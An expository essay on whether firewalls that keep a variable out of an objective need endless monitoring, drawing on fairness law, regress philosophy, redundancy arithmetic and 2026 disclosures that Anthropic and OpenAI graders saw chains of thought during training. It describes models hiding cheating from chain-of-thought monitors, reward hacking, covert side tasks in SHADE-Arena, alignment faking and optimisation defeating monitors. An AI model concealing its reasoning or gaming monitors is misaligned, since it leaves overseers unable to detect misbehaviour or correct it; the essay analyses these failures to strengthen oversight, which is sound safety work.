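# The audit-regress argument: does every firewall between prediction and objective need its own monitor?

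## What does it mean to predict with a variable but keep it out of the objective?

The audit-regress argument concerns systems that use a piece of information for one purpose but have to ignore it for another. An insurer may know a customer's sex but be legally barred from using it to set prices. A company may check its language model's written reasoning for signs of cheating but not want that reasoning to affect the model's reward in training. The usual remedy is a barrier that keeps the information out of the price or the reward. The barrier can fail, so somebody has to check it. That check can also fail, which seems to require a second check, and so on without end.

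An optimiser is any process that tries out candidates and keeps the ones that do better by some measure. A computer fitting a line through points is an optimiser, since it adjusts the slope until the line misses the points by as little as possible. A firm that promotes the staff who sell the most is another. The measure is the optimiser's objective, the score that training or selection pushes upward. An excluded variable is a quantity that people may use to predict or check something but that should have no influence on the objective. A firewall is any barrier meant to prevent this influence, such as a line of code that strips a column from a table or a rule about who may open a file. A monitor, or checker, is a process that checks whether a firewall holds, or whether the system behaves as its designers intended.

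"Predicting with" a variable has an exact meaning too. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, compare two versions of a decision problem, one where the decision-maker sees the variable before deciding and one where it does not. The variable is worth observing if the best attainable score is strictly higher in the first version. Their example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as the score. The program cannot measure physical activity directly, so a step count is useful to it. An estimate of walking distance computed from the step count is not useful, because it adds no information. They give a separate test for which variables the system would gain by influencing, and a designer may well want the system to observe a variable without influencing it.

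Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, such as writing a piece of software, usually many times. A grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The grader may be a short program that runs the software against a set of tests, or another language model with a marking scheme. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats. Nobody specifies how to do the task, so training strengthens whatever goes with a high reward, including habits the designers never intended. The obvious place for a firewall is therefore the grader's input. A designer who doesn't want some text to affect the reward doesn't pass it to the grader.

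### Three reasons to exclude a variable

A variable can become less reliable as evidence when a system is optimised against it. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and a monitor can search it for plans to cheat. If the grader also penalised suspicious reasoning, training would favour any change that removed the suspicious sentences. The model might stop cheating or might cheat without writing about it, and a monitor that reads only the text could no longer tell which had happened. Developers therefore try to keep the CoT away from the grader, but the barriers have sometimes failed unnoticed. The same reasoning applies to other systems. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) mentions a case where the designer chooses not to use a performance measure as a reward for one system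 because a second system relies on it.

Other variables are ones that a system should not try to change. A program that recommends news articles may predict clicks better if it can estimate the reader's political opinions, but its objective should not reward shifting them. Similarly, a trading program has to predict a share's price, but deliberately moving that price may be market manipulation, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

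The third reason is fairness. The law often forbids decision-makers to use a trait that predicts what they care about. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) collect examples from American law. Under the Affordable Care Act, health insurers may vary premiums only by age, area, smoking, and whether the plan covers one person or a family. Many states forbid insurers to discriminate against victims of domestic violence, who had paid more because they were at greater risk of death or injury. Such bans rest on the judgement that certain people should not bear a certain cost, even when the trait is predictive.

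### Why deleting the variable is not enough

The simplest firewall against using a variable, such as age, is to delete it from the data. A small example using only school algebra shows what goes wrong.

Suppose an employment office wants to predict how long people will stay out of work, y, so that it can offer help to those who need it most. It knows x, the time a person spent in their last job, and v, their age, which it is not supposed to use. Measure all three as distances from the average, in convenient units, so that each averages zero. Let the true relation be

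y = 2x + 3v.

Older people tend to have been in their jobs longer, so x and v go together: v rises by 0.5 for each unit of x, plus a remainder u that has nothing to do with x. Now delete v and fit a line to x alone. Substituting v = 0.5x + u gives

y = 2x + 3(0.5x + u) = 3.5x + 3u,

and the fitted coefficient on x comes out at 3.5. Of that, 2 is the effect of time in the job. The other 1.5 is the effect of age, which has come back under another name. Take two people of the same age whose time in the last job differs by 2 units. Their true outcomes differ by 4 and the fitted line puts them 7 apart, because it treats the one with the longer job as the older of the two, which is false.

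The alternative is to fit the model with v included, which yields the correct coefficients 2 and 3, and then score everybody as if they had the average v. Since the average here is zero, the score is 2x. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes this method and illustrates it with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, an American scheme that does roughly what the imaginary office does.

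The method has a price in accuracy, which is easy to work out if x and u each have a variance of 1.

| Rule | Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Use x and v | 2x + 3v | 0 |
| Delete v, fit on x | 3.5x | 9 |
| Fit on both, then set v to its average | 2x | 11.25 |
| Delete x as well | 0 | 21.25 |

Averaging predicts less accurately than deletion because 3.5 is by construction the best coefficient for a model that uses only x. It is still far more accurate than dropping x as well, which is the comparison Pope and Sydnor draw. They claim that their method removes proxy effects while maintaining accuracy relative to an outright restriction on contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores. An optimiser that maximises accuracy using only x will settle at 3.5, so somebody has to impose the coefficient of 2. A colleague who refits the model on x alone next year will undo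 that choice without using any forbidden data.

Whether the lost accuracy is a real loss depends on what y records. If people do stay out of work for 2x + 3v, the office gives up true information. But y may record past decisions, and 3v may be the prejudice of the clerks who made them. Measured against decisions without that term, the averaged rule makes no error, while the rule with v deleted is off by 1.5x, an average squared error of 2.25. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, similarly prove that a learner that averages over the protected attribute minimises its error on fair data even though it trained on unfair data, provided the discrimination enters as a separate added term.

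A model can give weight to a proxy that has no effect of its own. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives an example in which clerks set loan rates by salary and race and ignore the applicant's neighbourhood. A model trained on their records with race removed gives neighbourhood a weight in proportion to its correlation with race, and so reproduces redlining, the old practice of refusing loans by district. Something similar seems to have happened at Amazon. Prince and Schwarcz recount that the company abandoned a hiring program because it picked out men by proxies for sex in their résumés.

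Deleting the proxies as well is seldom practical. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) studied the tools that help American judges decide whom to detain before trial. The commonly used tools all leave out race, but nearly every input they use correlates with it. On data from New York City, two statistical corrections that removed both the direct and the proxy effects of race substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with those tools.

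Insurance mathematicians have a general form of the averaging step that also covers nonlinear models. It starts from μ(x, v), the best prediction given both variables. Deleting v means averaging μ(x, v) over the values of v that are likely for a person with that x, so the calculation contains a guess at v, as *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) makes explicit. The corrected price averages μ(x, v) over the same distribution of v for every customer, which removes the guess. The two prices agree if v adds nothing to the prediction once x is known. The correction still assumes that the model includes every relevant variable. If one is missing from the data and correlated with x, the coefficient on x will absorb its effect, just as it absorbed the effect of age.

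The averaging method needs v when it fits the model, so the office has to collect people's ages, store them and enter them into the computer. The excluded variable is therefore still in the system, and a firewall has to keep it away from the score.

### Noninterference and three kinds of leak

Computer security defines precisely what such a barrier should achieve. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) considered a machine with many users, each of whom gives commands and sees some output. One group of users does not interfere with a second if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. If the first group's commands are removed from any sequence and the machine is run again from the start, every member of the second group must see the same output as before. For example, suppose the first group can create, change and delete a file that did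 not exist at the start. A user in the second group who asks for the file must always be told that it does not exist, whatever the first group has done to it.

For a score the condition takes one line. Let v be the excluded variable, x all the other inputs, and S(x, v) the score. Noninterference holds if

S(x, v) = S(x, v′) for all x, v and v′.

The score must stay the same whenever v changes and the other inputs are held fixed. This is hard to check because it must hold for all inputs. Even a thousand pairs of inputs with equal scores do not prove it, though one pair with different scores refutes it. If x consists of twenty yes-or-no answers and v of one, a checker can try all 2,097,152 cases. If v is a page of reasoning, no checker can try every possible page, so confidence has to come from the code, because a function that never receives v cannot depend on it. Somebody must then confirm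 that the running program matches the design, as Goguen and Meseguer also insist.

Noninterference is a narrower property than it may seem. The scores 3.5x and 2x both have it, since v appears in neither, but 3.5x still scores people partly on their presumed age. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside leaks in which someone uses logic or statistics to infer forbidden information from information they are allowed to have. Noninterference also doesn't make a score unrelated to v. In the employment example, x is on average 0.4 higher for each extra unit of v, so even the corrected score, 2x, rises by 0.8. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the variable was off limits. Prince and Schwarcz argue that bans on truly predictive traits exist to prevent certain outcomes for certain people. On that view, a procedure that excludes the trait but produces much the same outcomes has achieved little.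 For a CoT, the worry is instead that the reasoning will stop being honest evidence. The designer does not mind if good answers tend to come with good reasoning.

Noninterference, or the purpose behind it, can fail in three ways. In a direct leak, the scoring code reads the excluded variable, as when a bug sends the chain of thought to the grader along with the answer. In spillover, training on permitted signals changes the variable even though the code never reads it. For example, the same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answer, so rewarding the answer can alter the reasoning. In a leak through selection, people or programs use the variable to choose between systems. If a team trains ten models without showing their reasoning to any grader, then reads the reasoning and releases the model that looks most honest, it has made honest-looking reasoning part of the objective.

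## How does the audit-regress argument run, and is the regress vicious?

The audit-regress argument is that a firewall needs a monitor, that monitor needs another, and so on without end. The numbered premises below are a reconstruction. Each assumption has its own line because critics dispute different ones.

### Two versions of the argument

The reliability version concerns components that break.

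1. Any firewall can fail without anybody noticing.
2. Nobody should rely on a component that can fail unnoticed unless a monitor checks it.
3. Every monitor is also a component that can fail unnoticed, and anyone who relies on a monitored firewall relies on the monitor too.
4. No monitor can check itself, either directly or through a circle of other monitors.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the firewall needs a monitor. Premises 2 and 3 imply that this monitor also needs a monitor, and premise 4 requires a new one. The same step applies to the new monitor, so the series has no last member. Nobody can build an endless series of monitors, so nobody should rely on any firewall. Without premise 4, two monitors could check each other, and no further monitors would be needed.

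The optimisation version concerns what people do with a monitor's verdict. It applies even to a monitor that never breaks down.

5. A monitor is useful only if its verdict has consequences, such as stopping a training run or discarding a model.
6. If the verdict has consequences, systems with good verdicts survive and the others do not, so the verdict becomes part of the objective whatever the scoring code contains.
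7. Selection for good verdicts favours anything that produces one, including changes that hide a problem from the monitor.
8. The verdict therefore needs a firewall of its own, to keep it out of the objective.
9. Every firewall needs a monitor.

Premise 9 leads back to premise 5, and the steps repeat. Premise 6 describes a leak through selection, as when a team trains ten models and releases the one whose reasoning looks most honest. Premises 5 and 8 are also in tension, because a verdict that never affected any decision about training or release would be perfectly protected but, by premise 5, useless. Designers can only limit the consequences, for instance by letting a verdict block a release but never choose between training runs. How much distortion remains is an empirical question.

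### Two senses of "need"

Premise 9 says a firewall needs a monitor, and premise 2 amounts to the same claim about every component. "Need" can mean two things here. A firewall *functionally* needs a monitor if it would not hold without one. It *evidentially* needs one if, without a check or a proof, nobody has good reason to believe it holds.

Firewalls made of code seldom need a monitor in order to work. A function that never receives the chain of thought is unaffected by it, whether or not a monitor is running. Firewalls made of rules may need one, since staff may respect a ban on opening a file partly because they expect somebody to read the access log. The economists' question of who monitors the monitor then arises too, because whoever reads the log needs a reason to do it properly.

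If "need" is functional, premise 2 is false for most code. The evidential reading is more plausible, although a proof or a single careful inspection may replace a standing monitor. But this reading weakens the conclusion, because the reliability version then shows at most that nobody has good reason to trust firewalls, even though they might all be working.

The optimisation version depends on both senses. Premises 6 and 7 describe effects on the systems themselves, which occur whatever anyone believes. A team that is certain that its monitor is accurate still changes its stock of models by discarding the ones the monitor flags. Premise 8 is functional too, because it says the verdict will deteriorate without protection. Only premise 9 is about evidence. Proof that the monitor was accurate last month is a poor reply to this version, because a month of selection may have produced models that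 the monitor misjudges.

### When is an infinite regress a problem?

Philosophers call a regress vicious if it gives a reason to reject the theory that produces it, and benign if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two regresses of the same form. In the first, every natural number has a successor, which has its own successor, and so on. Few people object to this, because there is no reason to think the numbers run out. In the second, every event is caused by an earlier event, so the series of events is also endless. But there is good evidence that past time is finite, and some reason to think that every change takes a minimum time. If both are true, an endless series of events would not fit into the past.

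Monitors resemble the events, because people have to build them with finite time and money. That counts against premise 2 at least as much as against firewalls. If the premise were applied strictly, no one could rely on a car's brakes or a bank's vault, since mechanics and locksmiths can make mistakes too. People rely on brakes with good reason, so the premise must be too strict.

An endless chain of checks may still seem to be missing something. The encyclopedia gives the example of Anne, who borrowed a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne has gained a bag, but nobody has lost one, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. If each monitor borrowed its trustworthiness from the next in the same way, an endless chain would not explain where the trust came from.

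Whether a monitor borrows its ability to catch leaks from another monitor depends on a distinction that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Bob Hale. An explanation is transmissive if whatever does the explaining must itself have the property in question, as Breanna must have sugar in order to lend it. A monitor's ability to catch leaks comes from its code and the data it receives, not from another monitor, and a second monitor that finds the first in good order doesn't add to that ability. The functional regress is therefore harmless for code.

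The evidential case is harder, because the second monitor's report seems not to be evidence until somebody has certified that monitor. Peter Klein, a philosopher who defends endless chains of reasons, denies the corresponding claim about beliefs. In his view, one proposition can be a reason for another simply by making it sufficiently probable, even though a further reason for the first must also be available. The same could be true of monitors. Suppose 20 out of 100 firewalls leak, and a monitor catches 90% of leaks and never raises a false alarm. It passes the 80 sound firewalls and 2 of the leaky ones, so a clean report lowers the chance of a leak from 20% to 2/82, or about 2.4%. The report is good evidence even though nobody has certified the monitor as infallible. However, the calculation relies on the 90% figure, and asking where that figure came from restarts the argument.

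Since ancient times philosophers have seen three ways for such a chain to go. It can stop at something that needs no further support (foundationalism), loop so that its members support one another or the system is supported as a whole (coherentism), or go on forever (infinitism). For firewalls, stopping means finding a component that needs no monitor, such as an auditor that no feedback alters, a small trusted core, or a design backed by a proof. Looping means letting checkers check themselves or each other, contrary to premise 4. An endless chain of monitors looks hopeless as an engineering plan, but Klein's infinitism requires only that further reasons be available. A team could adopt a modest version of his view by being ready to investigate the next specific doubt, without building a monitor for it in advance.

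An endless chain has another weakness, which the encyclopedia illustrates with an example from Graham Priest. In an infinite row of objects, each object becomes active only if the next one activates it. They could all be active, in which case each one's state is explained by its neighbour's, but they could equally all be passive, and nothing in the row determines which. A series of monitors can have the same problem. Each monitor approves the one below it, but their favourable reports would be identical if all the monitors had missed the same leak.

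In *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (2001), Nolan argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that some are objectionable only because they multiply entities without enough benefit. The encyclopedia reports his example of the theory that the Earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. Two turtles are more absurd than one, and seven million are worse still, so the infinite version is the limit of a series that was getting worse from the start. On this view, judging a regress can require weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, and for monitors much of that weighing is arithmetic.

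### How much does another layer add?

Suppose a firewall leaks and n layers of monitoring stand behind it. The layers may all examine the firewall, or each may recheck the work of the one before. Each layer misses the leak with probability p. There is also a probability c that a common cause defeats every layer at once, for example because all the monitors send their alarms to one engineer who is on holiday. If there is no common cause, the layers fail independently, and the chance that all of them miss is p multiplied by itself n times. Together,

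chance that all n layers miss = c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

With p = 0.1 the results are as follows.

| Layers | No common cause (c = 0) | c = 0.02 | Reduction from the last layer (c = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

Each new layer removes a tenth as much risk as the one before it. By the third layer, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, and a thousand more layers of the same kind would not bring the risk below 0.02. The reliability version is right that no finite chain reaches certainty, but adding layers also soon stops being worthwhile, and the faults that the layers share determine how much risk remains.

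The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied how far a machine can outperform its own parts. One of his methods runs three copies of a machine and passes their outputs to a component that takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting component also makes mistakes, with probability ε, and when it does it reverses the result. The chance of a wrong final output is therefore

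ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.037. Taking a new vote on the outputs of three such machines gives 0.014, and another round gives 0.011. With further rounds the figure settles at about 0.0103, just above the error rate of a single voter, because, as von Neumann points out, a machine whose output comes from one last component cannot be more reliable than that component. Repeated voting works only if ε is below 1/6, because with worse voters each round moves the output closer to a coin toss.

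He got around the limit by having no single last component. Every message travels on a bundle of many lines, and it counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. Other components continually restore bundles that start to drift. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, the chance that a bundled operation malfunctions is about 3 in 100 for bundles of 1,000 lines and a few in ten billion for bundles of 10,000. So a finite machine with no perfect part can be as reliable as its builder likes, which contradicts the intuition that a system checked by fallible parts must inherit their fallibility.

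The result depends on the parts failing independently, an assumption von Neumann made for simplicity. He called it "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the machine. Even in his idealised design, the lines of each bundle must be shuffled at random, because otherwise errors can persist in the circuit and recur.

### Do checks fail together in practice?

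Software engineers tried to apply the same idea to programs. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the versions all run and vote on the output. Copies of one program would share every mistake, so the method relies on different programmers making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

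Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, were told not to discuss the project, and had to get their versions through 200 tests before the experiment. The researchers ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99% of the inputs.

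Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers examined first always involved students from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

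From the published counts one can work out how a small group of these programs, picked at random, would have done.

| Versions picked at random | Inputs per million on which all fail | The same if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the reliability of a pair by a factor of 36, and of a group of three by a factor of about 7,000. But adding a second version eliminated 98% of the undetected failures, if a disagreement between the two counts as a warning. A third version reduced them further, so a single common cause that defeats every layer is too simple a description of these data. Different groups of programs shared different weaknesses.

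A mistake common to all 27 versions and the reference program would not have appeared in the results. Knight and Leveson thought such a mistake possible but very unlikely. Even so, it is the fault that c stands for, and comparing the versions with one another cannot reveal it. Knight and Leveson limited their finding to one small program and allowed that a system with more versions might still reach the required reliability. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating its claims.

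Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. The lower cost removes one of the old objections but does not make the versions independent, and versions from one model may well share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

AI safety measures raise the same problem. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, so the last nine add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods require few extra resources to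 use with current systems: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. According to their table, the same five conditions threaten all three. One is that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its designers' aims.

Other pairs overlap much less. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, shares only one clear weakness in the table with a method that reads and alters a model's internal representations. The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no measured failure rates. It covers training methods rather than monitoring, but the same reasoning applies to monitors. Five monitors that all read the chain of thought will miss a plan that the model never writes down, but a sixth that examines the model's actions might catch it.

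### When is another layer worth its cost?

Let D be the expected loss if nobody checks the firewall, which is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. When n layers are already in place, adding another reduces the expected loss by D(1 − c)pⁿ(1 − p). It is worth having if this exceeds its cost, k:

D(1 − c)pⁿ(1 − p) > k.

If D is $100,000 and k is $1,000, with p = 0.1 and c = 0.02 as before, the first layer saves $88,200 and the second saves $8,820. The third saves only $882, which is less than k, so the team should stop at two. If the stakes were ten times higher, it should stop at three. With two layers, halving the chance of a common cause would save $990, more than the $882 from adding a third layer. With three layers, it would save $999, while a fourth layer would save $88. Beyond the first few layers, money is better spent on making the checks different from one another.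 Dung and Mai similarly advise researchers to favour methods that fail in unusual circumstances, often even over methods that fail less.

If the layers differ in quality, or overlap as the students' programs did, the formula needs a more general form. A new layer is worth adding if the expected loss that gets past all the existing layers, multiplied by the share the new layer would catch, exceeds its cost, k. How well the layer performs by itself matters much less. In the missile experiment, an average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but on inputs where one version had failed, another picked at random failed about 1.8% of the time. Where two had failed, a third failed about 8.5% of the time.

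Each added layer of monitoring has drawbacks besides its price. If each monitor wrongly raises the alarm on 5% of sound firewalls, and any alarm stops work, three independent monitors will stop work on about 14% of sound firewalls. A monitor that reads the excluded variable also creates another route for that variable to reach the people who choose between systems. Knight and Leveson mention that even in hardware, redundancy can lower a system's reliability by adding components that can fail.

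A team has to estimate p and c, and here part of the regress returns. It can estimate p by planting leaks and counting how many a monitor misses, and it can test several monitors together in the same way. If at least one monitor catches each of 149 planted leaks, the team can be 95% confident that the chance of a joint miss is below 2%, at least for leaks like the ones it planted. But showing by the same method that ten protections jointly fail less than once in ten billion trials would take about 30 billion trials without a failure, or some 950 years at one a second. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require, and that the informal arguments for independence are too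 weak to justify assuming it. A claim that many layers make failure almost impossible therefore usually depends on an assumption of independence that nobody has tested.

All these calculations treat p as fixed, which is reasonable when a leak is an accident. In the optimisation version of the argument, p does not stay fixed. Suppose every model a team trains cheats, one monitor misses 10% of cheats, and the team trains a new model whenever the monitor flags the last one. After ten attempts, the chance that a cheating model has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Three independent monitors with a joint miss rate of one in a thousand only delay this, since the chance reaches 63% after a thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning can make far more attempts than that and, unlike the team, it builds on the ones that succeed. In this version, reducing the number of attempts in which the monitor's verdict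 influences training helps more than adding another monitor.

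## What happened when barriers around the chain of thought failed unnoticed?

The reliability version of the argument assumes that any firewall can fail unnoticed. Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed such a failure in 2026. Both companies try to keep their models' chains of thought away from graders, because rewarding or punishing the reasoning can make it useless as evidence. They found that some graders had nevertheless received chains of thought during the training of several models.

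### Anthropic's error

In April 2026, while assessing the risks of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had allowed the reward code to see the chain of thought during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the error affected about 8% of episodes (individual attempts at a training task). These episodes all came from three kinds of environment (a task together with the software that runs and scores it): using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

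A separate error in Opus 4.6 caused a second, much smaller leak. It exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Finding this leak evidently did not lead anyone to the large one in the same model. The chain of thought of Claude Opus 4, an older model, was open to oversight for a different reason. Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training. A detector can't catch that kind of failure because it needs a rule to test against.

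Anthropic already had other checks in place. Before training, it reviews environments for ways to cheat and for prompts that do not match what the reward code rewards, and it has fixed numerous problems found this way. During training, monitors search the episodes for misbehaviour. Anthropic tested a key component of these monitors on realistic reward hacks, which are tricks for earning reward without doing the task properly. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough for Anthropic to rate them as severe. Both checks look for flaws in the tasks or misconduct by the model. An episode looks the same whether or not the reward code also received a copy of the reasoning, so a monitor that reads only episodes cannot detect this failure.

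The exposure may have done no harm. A script that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward whatever reasoning it receives, so its score still satisfies noninterference. But in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are trained to rate responses as people would. If the reasoning includes a plan to fake the result, a preference model may well give a lower rating, even if it is meant to judge only whether the task is complete. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

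SHADE-Arena is an evaluation that gives a model a secret task to carry out alongside its official one. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. A second evaluation of the same type showed little change. The rise on SHADE-Arena could come from the error or from Mythos Preview being more capable. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 cannot separate the two explanations, because Opus 4.6 had the same error.

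In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. At least in mathematics, the model was therefore not relying on a code hidden in its choice of words, though it could still have been leaving some of its reasoning out.

Anthropic's safety case did not depend heavily on the reasoning text being complete. The company has little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning fully and accurately. It claims only that if a topic is missing from Mythos Preview's reasoning text, the model is probably not working through that topic in many successive steps. The same error would have done more damage to a safety case that relied on the chain of thought to reveal bad intentions.

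### How many samples would have found the leak?

Someone could have checked the exact input the reward code received in a random sample of episodes. If a share f of episodes is exposed, a sample of n episodes misses every exposed one with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.08 and n = 100, this is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. A 95% chance of finding at least one exposed episode requires (1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or about 3/f episodes when f is small. The middle row of the table gives the share in OpenAI's case.

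| Share of episodes exposed | Where it occurred | Chance that 100 samples all miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.0002 | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.22 | 199 |
| 0.01% | Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error (upper limit) | 0.99 | about 30,000 |

Anyone who had read 36 of the inputs for Mythos Preview would probably have found an error that affected three models. Reading that many takes a few hours. If a tired reader notices an exposed chain of thought only half the time, the share of inputs in which they would catch the error falls from 8% to 4%, and the chance of finding nothing in 100 samples rises from 0.02% to 1.7%. A reader who doesn't know that the reasoning shouldn't be there won't recognize the error, however many samples they read.

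The 0.01% leak would affect a thousand episodes in a training run of ten million, which might be enough to matter, but a reader would have to check 30,000 randomly chosen inputs to be reasonably sure of finding one. Targeted sampling can require far fewer inputs. If all the exposed episodes fell in the last 1% of training, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and 299 samples from that part would give the same chance of finding one as 30,000 from the whole run. Similarly, a fault that affects every episode in an environment will show up in a single input from that environment, however rarely the environment comes up in training. Checking a few inputs from each environment is therefore better than drawing the same number at random from the whole run, which may miss the rare environments. Engineers also change environments during training, so they would need to repeat the check after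 each change.

### Changing only the chain of thought

Sampling inputs shows whether the reward code receives the chain of thought, but not whether the reasoning changes the reward. A paired run can test that. The tester scores a finished episode, replaces the chain of thought with a different one, leaves everything else unchanged, and scores the episode again. This tests the definition of noninterference directly by comparing S(x, v) with S(x, v′), where v is the chain of thought and x is the answer, the actions and anything else that the reward code reads. The model must not redo the task with the new reasoning, because that might change the answer, and reasoning is allowed to affect the reward by improving the answer.

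The replacements should include passages that a grader is likely to react to, such as a confession or a boast that the answer is certainly right, because a grader might ignore a reworded chain of thought but punish an open plan to cheat. A computer can repeat the test on thousands of episodes without anybody reading them. The test can also reveal influence by a route that a human reader might overlook, such as a file with a harmless name that contains a summary of the reasoning, as long as the tester regenerates that file from the new reasoning.

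If the grader is an ordinary program that always gives the same reward for the same input, one pair with different rewards proves a leak. A language model grader, however, may give different marks to identical text. Suppose it marks out of ten and its marks for the same text have a standard deviation of one point. The average difference between the two versions over n pairs then has a standard error of √(2/n) points. If the chain of thought lowers the mark by 0.1 on average, the effect is twice the standard error, and so just about visible, after 800 pairs. If it lowers the mark by 0.01, reaching the same threshold takes 80,000 pairs.

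Strictly speaking, a language model that reads the chain of thought almost certainly violates noninterference, since any change in its input could change a borderline mark. Training is more sensitive to changes that consistently favour one kind of reasoning, because random changes largely cancel out. But training also averages over far more episodes than most tests do, so it can respond to a consistent effect too small for the test to distinguish from noise.

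### OpenAI's error

That difficulty was central to the second case, a failure of its own that OpenAI described in May 2026. During some of the training of several recent models, the language models that graded their attempts could see the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI had shown a draft of its account to outside AI safety researchers, who published their assessment as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

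OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking that little harm had followed. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable effect on the rewards. It also found that a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

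Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Before seeing the evidence, it was reasonable to fear a large effect, which would have shown up in both the rewards and the score.

A small effect might not have shown up. OpenAI's baseline for the first comparison was how often two graders agree when neither can see the reasoning and their instructions differ slightly. Redwood points out that if two such graders disagree 3% of the time, a further 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning could go unnoticed. If access instead moved the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases, the average shift would be at most 0.01 points, which would take 80,000 pairs to detect in the example above.

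Redwood also describes how the monitorability score could miss real damage. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power for itself in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader penalized only those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the score would not change. Since the grader scored 1.5% of attempts, these remarks would occur in 15 attempts per million. (Redwood gives the figure as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) Someone sampling the whole run at random would need to read about 200,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

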